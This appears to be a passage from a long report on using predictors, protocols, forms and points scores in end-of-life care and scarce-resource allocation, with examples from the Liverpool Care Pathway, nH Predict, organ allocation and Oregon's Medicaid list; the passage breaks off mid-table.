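### When advice becomes an order

The designers of these predictors mostly want them to advise, not decide. Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, doubt that the advice would stay optional. American courts prefer substituted judgment to best interests when there is evidence of what the patient would want, and a hospital might treat an accurate predictor as the best possible evidence. Doctors and relatives could then feel morally or legally bound to follow its advice, even if they believed that doing so would harm the patient.

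In their example, a woman is on a ventilator and her kidneys are failing. Her children think dialysis won't help her, but the algorithm predicts that she would want it, partly because of her Facebook posts from three years ago. Her children have watched her decline since those posts, and they know that she liked to appear cheerful to her friends. The prediction was supposed to relieve them of a burden, but now they have to argue against it.

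A more accurate predictor might even make things worse for some patients. People tend to underestimate how good life with a disability such as a spinal cord injury can be, and an accurate predictor would reproduce this mistake. Doctors can tell a capable patient how others have adapted and let her reconsider, but they can't do that with a prediction.

Earp and colleagues reply that families could decline to consult the predictor, unless the patient had asked for its use, and that people should remain responsible for the decision. They add that families already have to justify their views when they disagree with doctors, and that a conflicting prediction might expose a relative who was acting on their own wishes or financial interests. (One co-author, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, which the paper discloses.) An anonymous reviewer was not convinced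 and called the predictor "sort of a Pandora's box", because even an optional tool might make surrogates feel obliged to use it. Earp and colleagues concede the risk and propose small trials to measure the pressure on surrogates before any wider use.

The little evidence so far on whether people follow recommendations is mixed. Surrogates in the dilemma training study were much less accurate than the model, so they can't have followed it consistently. In the study by Sim and colleagues, people who saw a recommendation opposed to their own choice switched to it in nine of 19 cases, although they were deciding for themselves and knew their own preferences better than any relative could. Neither study tested families in a hospital with a doctor waiting for their decision.

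### Asking people beforehand

Much of the dispute about authority would disappear if patients settled it in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested that people could say in an advance directive whether they would rather have a surrogate or a predictor decide for them. English law would not let anyone appoint software as a decision-maker, but a patient could tell her husband how much weight to give a prediction. She would be delegating part of the decision, and he could point to her instructions if a doctor or another relative objected.

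A predictor could also be used before the patient loses capacity. Earp and colleagues discuss Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style's suggestion that it could draft an advance directive for the patient to correct and approve. Her approval would make the prediction her own decision, and her corrections would show how often the predictor was wrong. But she might accept a choice because it is already filled in. In Halpern's experiment, many seriously ill patients who were given a form with a box already ticked kept that choice, whichever it was. Sim and colleagues reduced this problem by asking people for their own choice before showing them the program's.

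Some patients cannot name anyone they trust to decide for them, as was true of six of the 15 people in the Singapore study. Their treatment would otherwise be left to doctors or a public guardian who had never met them, so even a modest predictor might be an improvement. But these patients would also have no relative at the bedside to notice if a prediction seemed out of character.

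## What happened when end-of-life care followed protocols, forms and scores?

Preference predictors are mostly prototypes, but hospitals and insurers have applied simpler rules to dying and very ill patients for decades. Some of these rules did what their designers hoped, while others went wrong for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their medical advice.

### A hospice routine for every hospital

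The Royal Liverpool University Hospital and the city's Marie Curie Hospice developed the Liverpool Care Pathway to bring hospice standards to cancer patients dying in hospital. Its use later spread to nursing homes and private homes, and to anyone whom staff expected to die within two to three days. The pathway gave doctors and nurses who were not specialists in palliative care a set of prompts and a single shared record. Staff were to aim all care at comfort and dignity, reconsider tests and treatments that no longer helped, reassess the need for drugs every four hours, and look after the family as well as the patient.

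The pathway mainly formalised the options. Once a team had judged that someone was dying, it listed what to consider stopping and what to watch for. Patients who would otherwise have spent their last day having blood tests could benefit considerably. The government's end-of-life strategy and the General Medical Council both cited the pathway as good practice.

After alarming press reports, the care minister, Norman Lamb, asked Baroness Julia Neuberger to chair the Independent Review of the Liverpool Care Pathway. Her panel received 483 submissions from members of the public and met 113 people in person. In *More Care, Less Pathway* (2013), the panel concluded that patients died peacefully when staff used the pathway properly, but that its use was "not infrequently associated with poor care". The submissions show how poor care happened, but they can't show how common it was, because people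 with a grievance are more likely to write to an inquiry.

Some staff read the prompts as instructions and carried them out unless somebody stopped them. Families reported that proper assessments of the need for drugs ended when the pathway began. Staff then set up a syringe driver, a pump that delivers drugs under the skin, as the "next step", sometimes for patients who were not in pain. The panel noted that some dying people care most about staying lucid. A routine infusion of morphine and sedatives makes the wrong trade-off for them and leaves them unable to object.

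In other cases staff skipped the conversation, and relatives arrived to find that treatment had changed dramatically without warning. One family told a nurse that they did not want their relative resuscitated or force-fed, and two days later found him without intravenous fluids and almost unconscious. Many people told the panel that staff had treated agreement not to attempt resuscitation as agreement to the whole pathway.

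The law did not require consent to start the pathway, because the pathway was not a single treatment, but some steps within it, such as changes of medication, could need consent. The panel found that the paperwork did not make clear which steps needed consent and which needed only an explanation.

### Paying for the number of patients

Some local health bodies paid hospitals according to the percentage of dying patients they placed on the pathway. This replaced the goal, a comfortable death, with a proxy that was easier to measure. A manager could raise the percentage without making any patient more comfortable.

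Andrews and colleagues objected to using performance measures like this for weak recommendations. If 20 in every 100 dying patients would rather continue some treatment a little longer, a hospital that put 95 on the pathway would override the wishes of at least 15 of them. It would still earn more than a hospital that put 80 on the pathway.

The panel thought the payments "may well have encouraged" box-ticking and found that they fed suspicions that hospitals were hastening deaths for money, but it did not show that they changed anyone's care. On 15 July, responding to the review, the minister asked NHS England to end the payments immediately (Parallel Parliament, 2013).

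### Was the protocol at fault, or its use?

The panel wanted hospitals to replace the pathway within six to 12 months with an individual care plan for each patient, backed by guidance for particular diseases. Claud Regnard, a palliative care consultant, called the loss of the pathway a tragedy. Science 2.0's *Liverpool Care Pathway* reports that he compared it to banning the Highway Code, Britain's rulebook for road users, because of bad drivers.

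Much of the review supports him. The panel accepted the pathway's ethical principles and cited good evidence that painkillers and sedatives in appropriate doses do not hasten death. It also blamed short staffing at night and on weekends, which changing the paperwork would not fix. In a small survey of accredited care homes, most of those using the pathway found it beneficial.

But drivers have to pass a test, and many of the staff who used the pathway had little or no training in it. A protocol that works only for well-trained, sensitive teams is least useful where patients most need it. The pathway was meant to help staff who weren't experts in palliative care, so it's fair to judge it by how they used it.

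The panel also noted that almost ten years after the pathway began to spread, no independent study had followed patients over time to compare it with other care. Costantini and colleagues (2014) then published a randomised trial of an Italian version, with staff training, in 16 hospital wards. Families rated the overall quality of care at 70.5 out of 100 on wards with the pathway and 63.0 on the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Breathlessness and respect for the patient seemed to improve. These results don't suggest that the pathway was dangerous, but they aren't strong support for introducing one across a country.

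The pathway seems to have been medically sound but poorly designed. Starting it settled many decisions at once, and the choice to start depended on a prediction that doctors often get wrong. The panel's remedy also carries a risk, and the panel itself warned doctors not to return to treating dying patients as if they could always be cured. Without the pathway, an untrained doctor on a night shift still acts on habits, which families can't know in advance.

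### Writing the decision down in advance

A living will, a kind of advance directive, lists the treatments a person would accept or refuse in certain conditions. It formalises the patient's values instead of the hospital's routine, and the patient makes the choices, so it ought to avoid the pathway's main faults.

Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider (2004) argued in *Enough* that living wills had failed and that no redesign would fix them. For a living will to work, people must write one, know what they will want, express it accurately, and get the document to the bedside, where someone must interpret it correctly. Each step often fails. Only about 18% of Americans had a living will at the time, and a 2017 review by Yadav and colleagues still put the figure at 29%. Even if each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, a living will would work for only about a third of people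 (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Fagerlin and Schneider relied partly on a trial by Peter Ditto and colleagues (2001), which covered 401 people aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen. Neither reading the patient's directive nor discussing the patient's wishes helped surrogates predict what the patient would want. Fagerlin and Schneider recommended that most people appoint a surrogate instead of writing a living will. They recommended living wills only for people who face a foreseeable crisis and have specific, strong preferences about it. An example would be someone with motor neurone disease who is certain she never wants a ventilator.

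Physician orders for life-sustaining treatment, usually known as POLST, are meant to solve some of these problems. A clinician completes the form with a patient who is already seriously ill or frail, then signs it so that ambulance crews and hospitals can act on it at once. The patient decides whether to be resuscitated and chooses between full treatment, limited treatment and comfort care. Many versions of the form also cover feeding tubes.

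The orders often fail to match what patients currently want. Susan Hickman and colleagues (2021) interviewed 123 residents of Indiana nursing homes, and the surrogates of another 152 who lacked capacity, and compared their answers with the forms on file. Only 44% of the forms matched on all three of resuscitation, medical treatment and artificial feeding. The rate was 68% for forms with only comfort-focused orders and 27% for the rest. This is a demanding test, because a single difference counts as a mismatch. Some people had probably changed their minds since signing, but an ambulance crew would still follow the form.

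Care can also depart from what the form says. Lee, Brumback and colleagues (2020) studied chronically ill people hospitalized near the end of life. Among those whose forms limited treatment, 38% received intensive care that may have gone against the form. Some patients or their families may have decided at the time that they wanted more treatment.

Defenders of advance care planning have two good replies. The first is that written wishes do seem to affect care. Silveira, Kim and Langa (2010) looked at older Americans who had lost capacity before they died and had left written instructions. Of those who had asked for comfort care, 97% received it, as did 83% of those who had asked for limited care. (Families who agreed with the patient may have brought about some of this without the document.)

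The other reply is that critics treat the form as the whole of planning, when it is only part of it. Rebecca Sudore and Terri Fried (2010) argued that planning should prepare patients and surrogates to make decisions when the time comes, rather than settle those decisions years ahead. A trial by Karen Detering and colleagues (2010) supports this view. At a Melbourne hospital, trained staff helped some patients aged 80 or over to think through their goals, talk to their families and record their wishes. Among the 56 patients who died within six months, doctors knew and followed the wishes of 25 of the 29 who had this help, compared with eight of the 27 who did not. The relatives of those who had help also had less anxiety and depression after the death.

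This second reply implies that Fagerlin and Schneider were partly right. The Melbourne patients had both a conversation and a form, and the trial can't separate their effects. A clinic that copied only the form would be easier to audit and cheaper to run, but it would lack the part that the defenders consider essential. Halpern's experiment with ticked boxes illustrates what a form may record when nobody has talked the patient through it.

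### Predicting how long care should last

In the United States, a dispute about a score has reached the courts. Many older Americans receive their Medicare benefits from a private insurer, through a Medicare Advantage plan. After a serious illness or a fall, they may need a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. A program called nH Predict compares a patient with past patients to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will stay, how much function they will regain and what help they will need at home. UnitedHealth Group, the largest seller of these plans, owns naviHealth, which uses the program.

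Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, tells the story of the lead plaintiff's family. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's plan covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family thought he needed more and paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict instead of doctors to decide when to stop paying.

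UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool. Care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists or other health professionals, use it to prepare for discharge and to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still qualifies for cover. They may approve more care, but only a physician can refuse it, after looking at the individual case and, according to the company, without relying on the program.

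Even on the company's account, the estimate can affect when someone reviews whether payment should end. If the program predicts discharge on day 17, the coordinator may schedule the review for that day, while a patient with a longer prediction might be reviewed a week later. The coordinator can choose another date, but that takes a reason and some effort.

Targets would make it even harder for staff to depart from the estimate. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the health news site STAT that managers had set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. For a single predicted stay of 20 days, that is a margin of less than five hours, which no forecast of an old person's recovery could justify. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the complaint also alleges that the company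 disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. If these allegations are true, staff were working towards the predicted number of days rather than the patient's recovery.

The program could also turn past practice into a norm. The length of earlier patients' stays depended on their recovery, but also on whether they had family at home and when their insurers stopped paying. A prediction based on those stays may accurately forecast how long the next patient will stay and still be a poor guide to what that patient needs. If an insurer used such predictions to shorten stays, a later version of the program would learn from those shorter stays.

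Unlike the choice of whether to take docetaxel, these decisions can be partly checked against a rule. Medicare covers a stay if, among other conditions, the patient needs skilled care every day that only such a facility can practically provide. An appeal can test a refusal against that rule. Potter reports the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% describes only the refusals that were appealed, so it is not the program's error rate, though many people have since quoted it as one. Out of 10,000 refusals, those figures would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would have rechecked the other 9,980, and the patients who appealed may have had the strongest cases. The low rate of appeal is still worrying, because a right to challenge a decision protects few people if hardly anyone uses it.

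The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) mentions a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the company introduced a new manager, naviHealth, and a new program, nH Predict, together, the finding doesn't show which caused the increase.

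The case may not settle the larger issue either. In 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, leaving only the contract claims. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth broke its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to disclose documents about the program's aims and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, but not its data, source code or underlying medical guidelines, where an outsider would look for its value judgments.

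In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask the court to certify a class action and set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. Those dates may have moved. On 1 September she allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer, gave the plaintiffs more time for their expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new deadlines (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). Georgetown Law lists a further scheduling order on 18 September. At that point no court had ruled on whether nH Predict made the decisions. In a similar case against Humana, another large insurer that used the program, the two sides are also still arguing over a class action.

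### Modelling what intensive-care doctors would do

A tool developed in the Netherlands with Councyl, a Delft company, focuses on the combining rule. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) wanted to capture how intensive-care doctors decide whether to continue life support. They invited 75 doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals, and 36 completed the experiment. Each doctor read 25 invented cases and chose to continue treatment, continue it for a trial week, or withdraw it.

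A statistical model then estimated how much each of twelve factors affected those choices. Five describe how badly the heart, lungs, kidneys, brain and digestion would probably work after intensive care. The others are the patient's age, frailty, life expectancy before admission, current course, expected further stay and suffering, and the values of the patient or family. A doctor enters these details for a real patient and sees the share of colleagues expected to choose each option. In one example, only 9% would be expected to continue.

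Thoral and colleagues consider the model a good fit, with a McFadden's ρ² of 0.25. This measure is 0 for a model that does no better than its baseline and approaches 1 for one that predicts every choice with certainty. If the baseline treats the three options as equally likely, a score of 0.25 means the model typically gave the option a doctor chose a probability of about 44%, compared with 33% for the baseline. That's enough to identify what matters to the group, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about any particular choice.

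Age affected the decision more than any other factor. The cases used ages of 40, 55, 70 and 85, and each step up cut the odds of continuing rather than withdrawing to about a sixth of what they had been (*e*⁻¹·⁸⁵ ≈ 0.16). If doctors were evenly split between those two options for a 55-year-old, the model predicts that only about 14% would choose continuing for an otherwise identical 70-year-old. The model already includes frailty, life expectancy and organ damage, so either the doctors think age is further evidence about the prognosis, or they think an older person's life is less worth prolonging. Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't show why a factor mattered.

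The patient's values came second, and the tool reduces them to a single entry, which records future physical disability as either "possibly acceptable" or "most likely unacceptable". Neither setting fits a woman who could accept a wheelchair but not the loss of her memory, or the woman with end-stage cancer in the example from Kon and colleagues, who wants to stay alive until her daughter arrives.

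The tool's clearest benefit is that it shows which factors influence doctors' decisions. Those who helped design it had expected the length of a patient's further stay to matter, but it made no measurable difference. A department that saw how heavily its doctors weighed age could debate whether age should count that much, which is difficult while 36 doctors each weigh it privately.

What most colleagues would do is a much weaker guide to a decision about one patient, because it is not a standard of what is right for that person. Thoral and colleagues warn that the tool "may unintentionally reinforce majority opinions", which is partly why they show percentages instead of advice. Doctors can still feel pressure from the percentages. Suppose 60 doctors in 100 would withdraw treatment, and 10 of the other 40 change their minds when they see that figure, bringing the total to 70. If the developers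 updated the model with these choices, it would show 70% to the next group, although no doctor had learned anything new about patients.

Most doctors may also disagree with most patients. In similar experiments that Thoral and colleagues cite, members of the public were more likely than doctors and nurses to choose to withdraw treatment. Thoral and colleagues recommend testing the model with the public and patients' groups. They have not tested whether it improves decisions about real patients. The paper discloses that four of its ten or so contributors own, founded or work for Councyl.

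### A prompt to talk

Christopher Manz and colleagues (2020) used predictions differently at cancer clinics run by the University of Pennsylvania, to prompt clinicians to talk with patients about their goals. A machine-learning model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every week, clinicians received an email listing up to six of their high-risk patients with upcoming appointments. The email also showed how many conversations about goals they had recorded compared with their colleagues. Unless they had opted out, they received a text reminder on the day of the appointment. The messages did not recommend stopping or starting any treatment.

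The trial covered 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. Clinics began using the prompts at different times, in random order, so the researchers could compare visits before and after the change while allowing for trends over time. Among high-risk patients, the rate of recorded conversations rose from 3.6% to 15.2%. In a longer follow-up of 20,506 patients, published in 2023, Manz and colleagues also looked at treatment near death. Among patients who died, the share who had received chemotherapy or another systemic cancer drug in their last two weeks was 10.4% without the prompts and 7.5% with them. The prompts made no clear difference to the use of hospice or intensive care, or to how many people died in hospital.

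These results are encouraging but modest. About 85% of high-risk patients still had no recorded conversation, and the comparison of late chemotherapy rests on only 24 treated patients in the group without prompts. The trial also did not measure whether each patient's care matched their goals, and less chemotherapy is only a proxy for that. Several of Silvestri's patients would have accepted severe side effects for one more week of life, so they might have wanted a late infusion.

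A wrong prediction does less harm when it prompts a conversation, as here, than when it decides treatment. Manz and colleagues counted patients as high-risk when the model gave them at least a 10% chance of dying within 180 days. By the formula for action thresholds, this implies that a missed conversation is nine times as bad as one held too early. That seems about right, since an early conversation takes half an hour and perhaps causes some distress, and the patient can decline it. A rule that withdrew chemotherapy at the same 10% would be indefensible, because about nine in ten patients at that level of risk would still be alive six months later.

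A conversation also suits patients who want opposite things, because someone who wants every possible treatment and someone who wants to go home can both say so. The prediction only determines who gets asked first, and the program does not need a setting for what a month of life is worth. The four mechanisms behind the failures in the other cases therefore affect the prompt less, although they still affect it somewhat.

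| Mechanism | Under a verdict | Under the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy replaces the goal | Managers count patients on a pathway, or days against a forecast | Managers count recorded conversations, including hurried ones |
| A recommendation becomes a default | Treatment changes unless somebody objects | The reminder arrives unless the clinician opts out, but treatment stays the same |
| Past practice becomes a norm | The rule repeats earlier doctors' choices or earlier lengths of stay | The model learns from earlier deaths, so later deaths can show whether it is wrong |
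| The conversation is skipped | Staff can treat the rule's output as the answer | The output has no use except to start a conversation, though a busy clinician may ignore it |

Counting conversations is the prompt's weakest point. A clinic that paid doctors for each recorded conversation would soon have many records, and would repeat the mistake local health bodies made with the Liverpool pathway. It could guard against this by asking a sample of patients, a week later, whether anyone had talked to them about what mattered most to them and whether their treatment plan reflected it.

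## When should a community set one rule for everyone?

A cancer patient who refuses chemotherapy takes nothing away from anyone else, but a donated liver can save only one of the people who need it. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests Fixes for Persistent Geographic Inequity in Liver Transplants* reports that nearly 1,200 Americans died waiting for a liver in 2021. Even if everyone on the waiting list is well informed and knows what they want, respecting their choices doesn't determine who should get the next liver. The last free bed in an intensive care unit raises the same problem. Letting patients decide made sense for docetaxel because the person who chose also lived with the result, but a decision about who gets a liver or the last bed also affects whether someone else lives or dies.

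Each patient can still turn down an organ, but somebody else has to decide who gets the first offer, either case by case or by a rule.

### The trouble with judging each case

In the early 1960s, a dialysis centre in Seattle had far fewer machines than patients with failing kidneys, who would die without treatment. Doctors ruled out the people they thought medically unsuitable, and a committee of seven, including a banker, a minister and a housewife, chose among the rest without written criteria. The journalist Shana Alexander reported in Life magazine in 1962 that the members had discussed candidates' income, education, marriages and churchgoing. In 1968, two critics, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier, wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place for "a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys", meaning that the committee's choices disadvantaged nonconformists.

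The members seem to have been conscientious, but people without criteria tend to favour lives that look respectable to them. A rule agreed in advance makes this harder, because the people who write it don't know which patients it will put first. Patients can also read the rule, check whether the hospital followed it and argue for changing it.

A fair rule needs good reasons behind it and some way to ask for an exception. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on machine learning, uses work by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman to distinguish two complaints about arbitrary decisions. One is that similar people get different answers. The other is that the answers have no good reason behind them, as when a coach always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers. Setting one rule for everyone addresses only the first complaint. The rule can also fail in cases its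 designers didn't foresee. The chapter describes an automated system for allocating home care in which an assessor recorded that someone had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee.

### How a points score trades one claim against another

Since 2023, the US Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) has ranked candidates for donated lungs by a weighted sum of up to 100 points. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the weights, which changed in May 2026.

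| What earns points | Maximum before May 2026 | Maximum since |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years with a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Being hard to match because of blood type, immune sensitivity or height | 15 | 14.17 |
| Being under 18, or having once donated an organ | 25 | 23.61 |
| Being close to the donor's hospital | 10 | 15 |

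Lung patients get no points for time spent waiting, presumably because those who can wait longest tend to be the least ill. American kidney patients, many of whom live for years on dialysis, do get points for each year.

The formulas set how much these claims count against each other. A patient gets 4.7 points for each extra year they can expect to live in the five years after a transplant. Points for urgency rise steeply as expected survival without a transplant falls. A patient who would live through the whole coming year without one gets no points, one who would live for half the year gets 3.9, and one on the point of death gets 23.6. An extra year of life after a transplant therefore counts for slightly more than the difference between having a year left without one and having six months. This trade-off depends on the shape of the urgency curve as well as on the weights, and no medical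 finding could show that it is the right one.

A factor's weight alone is a poor guide to how much the factor matters. Distance's share of the score rose only from 10% to 15%, but OPTN also changed the scale that converts miles into points. Suppose a donor with type O blood dies, and two patients who could use the lungs differ only in blood type and distance. One has type O blood and is 900 nautical miles away. She gets extra points because she can usually accept lungs only from type O donors. The other has type A blood and is 300 miles away.

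| Points for blood type and distance | Type O, 900 miles away | Type A, 300 miles away |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2026 | 5.00 + 7.45 = 12.45 | 0.30 + 8.58 = 8.88 |
| Since May 2026 | 4.72 + 5.25 = 9.97 | 0.29 + 12.85 = 13.14 |

The 600 miles between them used to cost the first patient 1.1 points and now cost her 7.6, so the second patient gets the first offer. (This is one pair of patients. OPTN's simulations predicted little change in how often type O patients as a group get transplants.)

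### Asking the public about weights

OPTN has consulted patients and professionals on such weights, partly by asking them to compare criteria two at a time. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* invites them to do this for livers. Someone who considers urgency twice as important as survival after the transplant, and survival three times as important as distance, would weight them at 60%, 30% and 10% if they were the only criteria. For lungs, Organ Donation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) shows a public dashboard on which anyone could change the weights and see how the order of candidates changed.

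The dashboard seems the better method, because a person who thinks distance should count for 10% can't know what that means without seeing who moves up and who moves down. The results of both methods depend on who takes part, and people who volunteer for such exercises may not be typical of those who will need an organ, so it's sensible that a committee treats the answers as advice rather than simply adopting the average.

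Committees also need to know what each set of weights would do. In simulations by Valapour and others, several versions of the lung score cut deaths on the waiting list by 36% to 47% compared with the older system, and deaths fell further when distance counted for less. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports that early data since 2023 show more transplants and fewer deaths among people waiting.

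In *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution* (2019), Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues started from results instead of criteria. They simulated seven distribution schemes under many settings, as Wang explains. One scheme ranks every candidate in the country by urgency minus a penalty for distance. If the penalty is one point per 100 miles, a patient with an urgency of 35 who is 500 miles away scores 30 and ranks below a local patient with 32. If the penalty is half a point, she scores 32.5 and ranks above the local patient. Whoever sets the penalty makes the choice about values, and the rule then decides every case without further judgment.

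The simulations let policymakers discard any policy that is off the Pareto frontier. For example, policy A might result in 1,500 deaths a year and a wide gap in access between regions, policy B in 1,520 deaths and half that gap, and policy C in 1,530 deaths and the same gap as B. Nobody should choose C, because B has fewer deaths and the same gap. Choosing between A and B means deciding whether halving the gap is worth 20 more deaths a year, and Bertsimas and colleagues leave that decision to policymakers. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes a similar tool, which uses machine learning to help policymakers explore the frontier.

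### A rule that people skip

A ranking prevents favouritism only if people follow it. In November 2025, an official from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, told OPTN's lung committee that one in five organs had gone to patients out of order the year before (meeting minutes, OPTN, 2025).

Delay is one reason for skipping the list. After an initial hour to reply, hospitals get 30 minutes for each candidate, so working through the first 20 could take at least 11 hours. Skipping the list also brings back discretion. gutsandgrowth's *Fairness Lost*, a doctor's blog, quotes a press investigation which found that hospitals free to pick a recipient often chose healthier patients, who improve the hospitals' survival statistics.

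HRSA had found that skipping rose after the 2023 score widened the area over which hospitals share lungs. Giving distance more weight would put fewer hospitals at the top of each list. In simulations shown to the committee, this shortened the typical journey by about 100 miles, but it might slightly reduce transplants for children and for the shortest candidates, who are disproportionately women. Skipping had also declined recently without any change to the score. Twelve members voted to keep the score as it was and continue monitoring. When the vice chair asked for a fallback, nine chose the version that the board adopted three days later as an emergency measure.

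In a letter supported by 17 other patient groups, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) protested that the board had overridden unanimous experts and not told patients whether they would get a chance to comment. HRSA (2026) confirmed in May that the new weights were in effect and the public could comment until 3 July. The weights expire after 12 months unless the board makes them permanent. HRSA's *A Year in Review* adds that the agency told OPTN to pause related work on such scores until it had dealt with the skipping.

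### Would a language model choose the same patients?

A hospital could ask a language model to rank patients instead of agreeing on weights. *Who Gets the Kidney?* compared how models and people choose between two kidney patients, and it suggests what might go wrong.

In one test, the patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. Most models, like most people, favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers when only age or drinking differed. They matched the majority less reliably on dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer. Across 14 pairs, people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, but no model in the comparison had a rate much above 6%.

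People and models differed more when the considerations conflicted. In a test, 289 people generally gave age priority over drinking, while many models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the rest of the description, whereas people sometimes preferred an older patient to a young one who drank heavily and had had cancer.

The researchers then added the option of tossing a coin. People used it across most of the pairs, but the models hardly ever did, and rewording the option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference. After further training, smaller models chose the coin more often, but more than 60% of their coin tosses were in cases where the person had made a choice. They also failed to choose the coin in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had been undecided.

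Developers have since replaced most of these models, and real kidney allocation involves much more than three or four facts about each patient. Firm answers aren't necessarily a fault, since a public rule should give the same answer every time. The problem is that nobody chose to put drinking before age, or published that priority so that patients could object to it. A model that rarely rates two patients equally also gives no sign that a lottery might be fairer. When two people have equally good claims to a kidney, a coin toss at least gives them the same chance.

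### Oregon's priority list

Health budgets are scarce too, although the people who lose out are harder to identify than the next person on a waiting list. In the late 1980s, Oregon decided to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to everyone below the poverty line, and planned to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A state commission ranked more than 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments by cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). The quality-of-life weights came largely from a telephone survey of about 1,000 residents.

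*Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (Hadorn, 1991) describes the state's 1990 draft list. Capping a tooth cost $38.10 and improved a patient's quality of life by 0.08 for four years, or about $119 per QALY. Surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can kill the woman, cost $4,015 and improved quality of life by 0.71 for 48 years, or about $118 per QALY. These two treatments were next to each other on the list, as were splints for a painful jaw joint and surgery to remove an inflamed appendix.

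Some of the cost data were poor, but better data would not have removed the problem. The state could cap 105 teeth for the price of one operation, and by this formula the two purchases do almost equal good. Hardly anyone believes that 105 capped teeth make up for a woman's death. Hadorn attributed the public's reaction to the "rule of rescue", the sense of duty to save an identifiable person from dying. A defender of the formula might call that a bias in favour of dramatic cases, but one can also reject the ranking on the considered view that it is unfair for small benefits to many people to add up to outweigh one person's life.

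The commission withdrew the list. In 1991 it published another, which sorted 709 pairs into 17 categories, with treatments for fatal conditions near the top. The commissioners then moved items by hand when their positions looked unreasonable, and the legislature agreed to pay for the first 587. These changes corrected indefensible results, but they also brought back some of the discretion that a formula is supposed to remove. Such changes are easier to accept if officials publish a reason for each one and can apply it to similar treatments.

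### Do QALYs undervalue disabled people?

The federal government rejected Oregon's plan in 1992. It argued that the telephone survey had built prejudices about life with a disability into the ranking, which could violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. It approved a revised plan in 1993, after Oregon dropped the survey's scores.

The philosopher John Harris had made a more general objection in 1987, which he called double jeopardy. Suppose two people will die without a treatment that would give either of them 20 more years. One uses a wheelchair, and the formula values each year of her life at 0.7. Saving her produces 14 QALYs, compared with 20 for the other person. Her bad luck in becoming disabled now also gives her a weaker claim to stay alive.

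Peter Singer and colleagues replied in 1995 that people who did not know whether they would be disabled would choose the rule that produced the most healthy life overall, because it would give each of them the best prospects. But they might instead accept slightly worse prospects on average to be sure that nobody would pass them over for being disabled.

Another reply is to correct the weights. Disabled people often rate their lives higher than other people rate them, so the correct weight might be 0.95, and saving the woman would then produce 19 QALYs. However, this makes curing disability look less worthwhile. Restoring her ability to walk for 20 years would add 6 QALYs at the old weight but only 1 at the new one.

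Health services can avoid much of the problem by comparing treatments instead of patients. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) generally asks whether a drug is worth its cost for everyone with a condition. If it approves an antibiotic for pneumonia, a patient in a wheelchair gets it like anybody else. The problem remains for drugs that treat a disabling disease, because an added year of life still counts for less if the patient will stay disabled.

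The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses drug prices, therefore also reports a measure that gives every added year of life the same value, whoever lives it. Under that measure, both people in the example would gain 20. But a drug that added a year of constant nausea would score the same as one that added a comfortable year. Reporting both measures at least shows when a decision depends on how disability counts. These objections don't apply to using quality weights to advise one patient about her own options, because the same person then has both the gains and the losses.

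### What could make a rule legitimate?

People who can't agree on the right weights may still agree on a fair way to choose them. In 1997, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed such a procedure, which they called accountability for reasonableness. The change to the lung score met some of its four conditions better than others.

| Condition | What it requires | The change to the lung score |
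|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The decision and its reasons are public | OPTN published the exact formulas and its reasons, but invited comments only after deciding |
| Relevance | The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant | Orderly allocation is a relevant reason, though the committee doubted that the change would achieve it |
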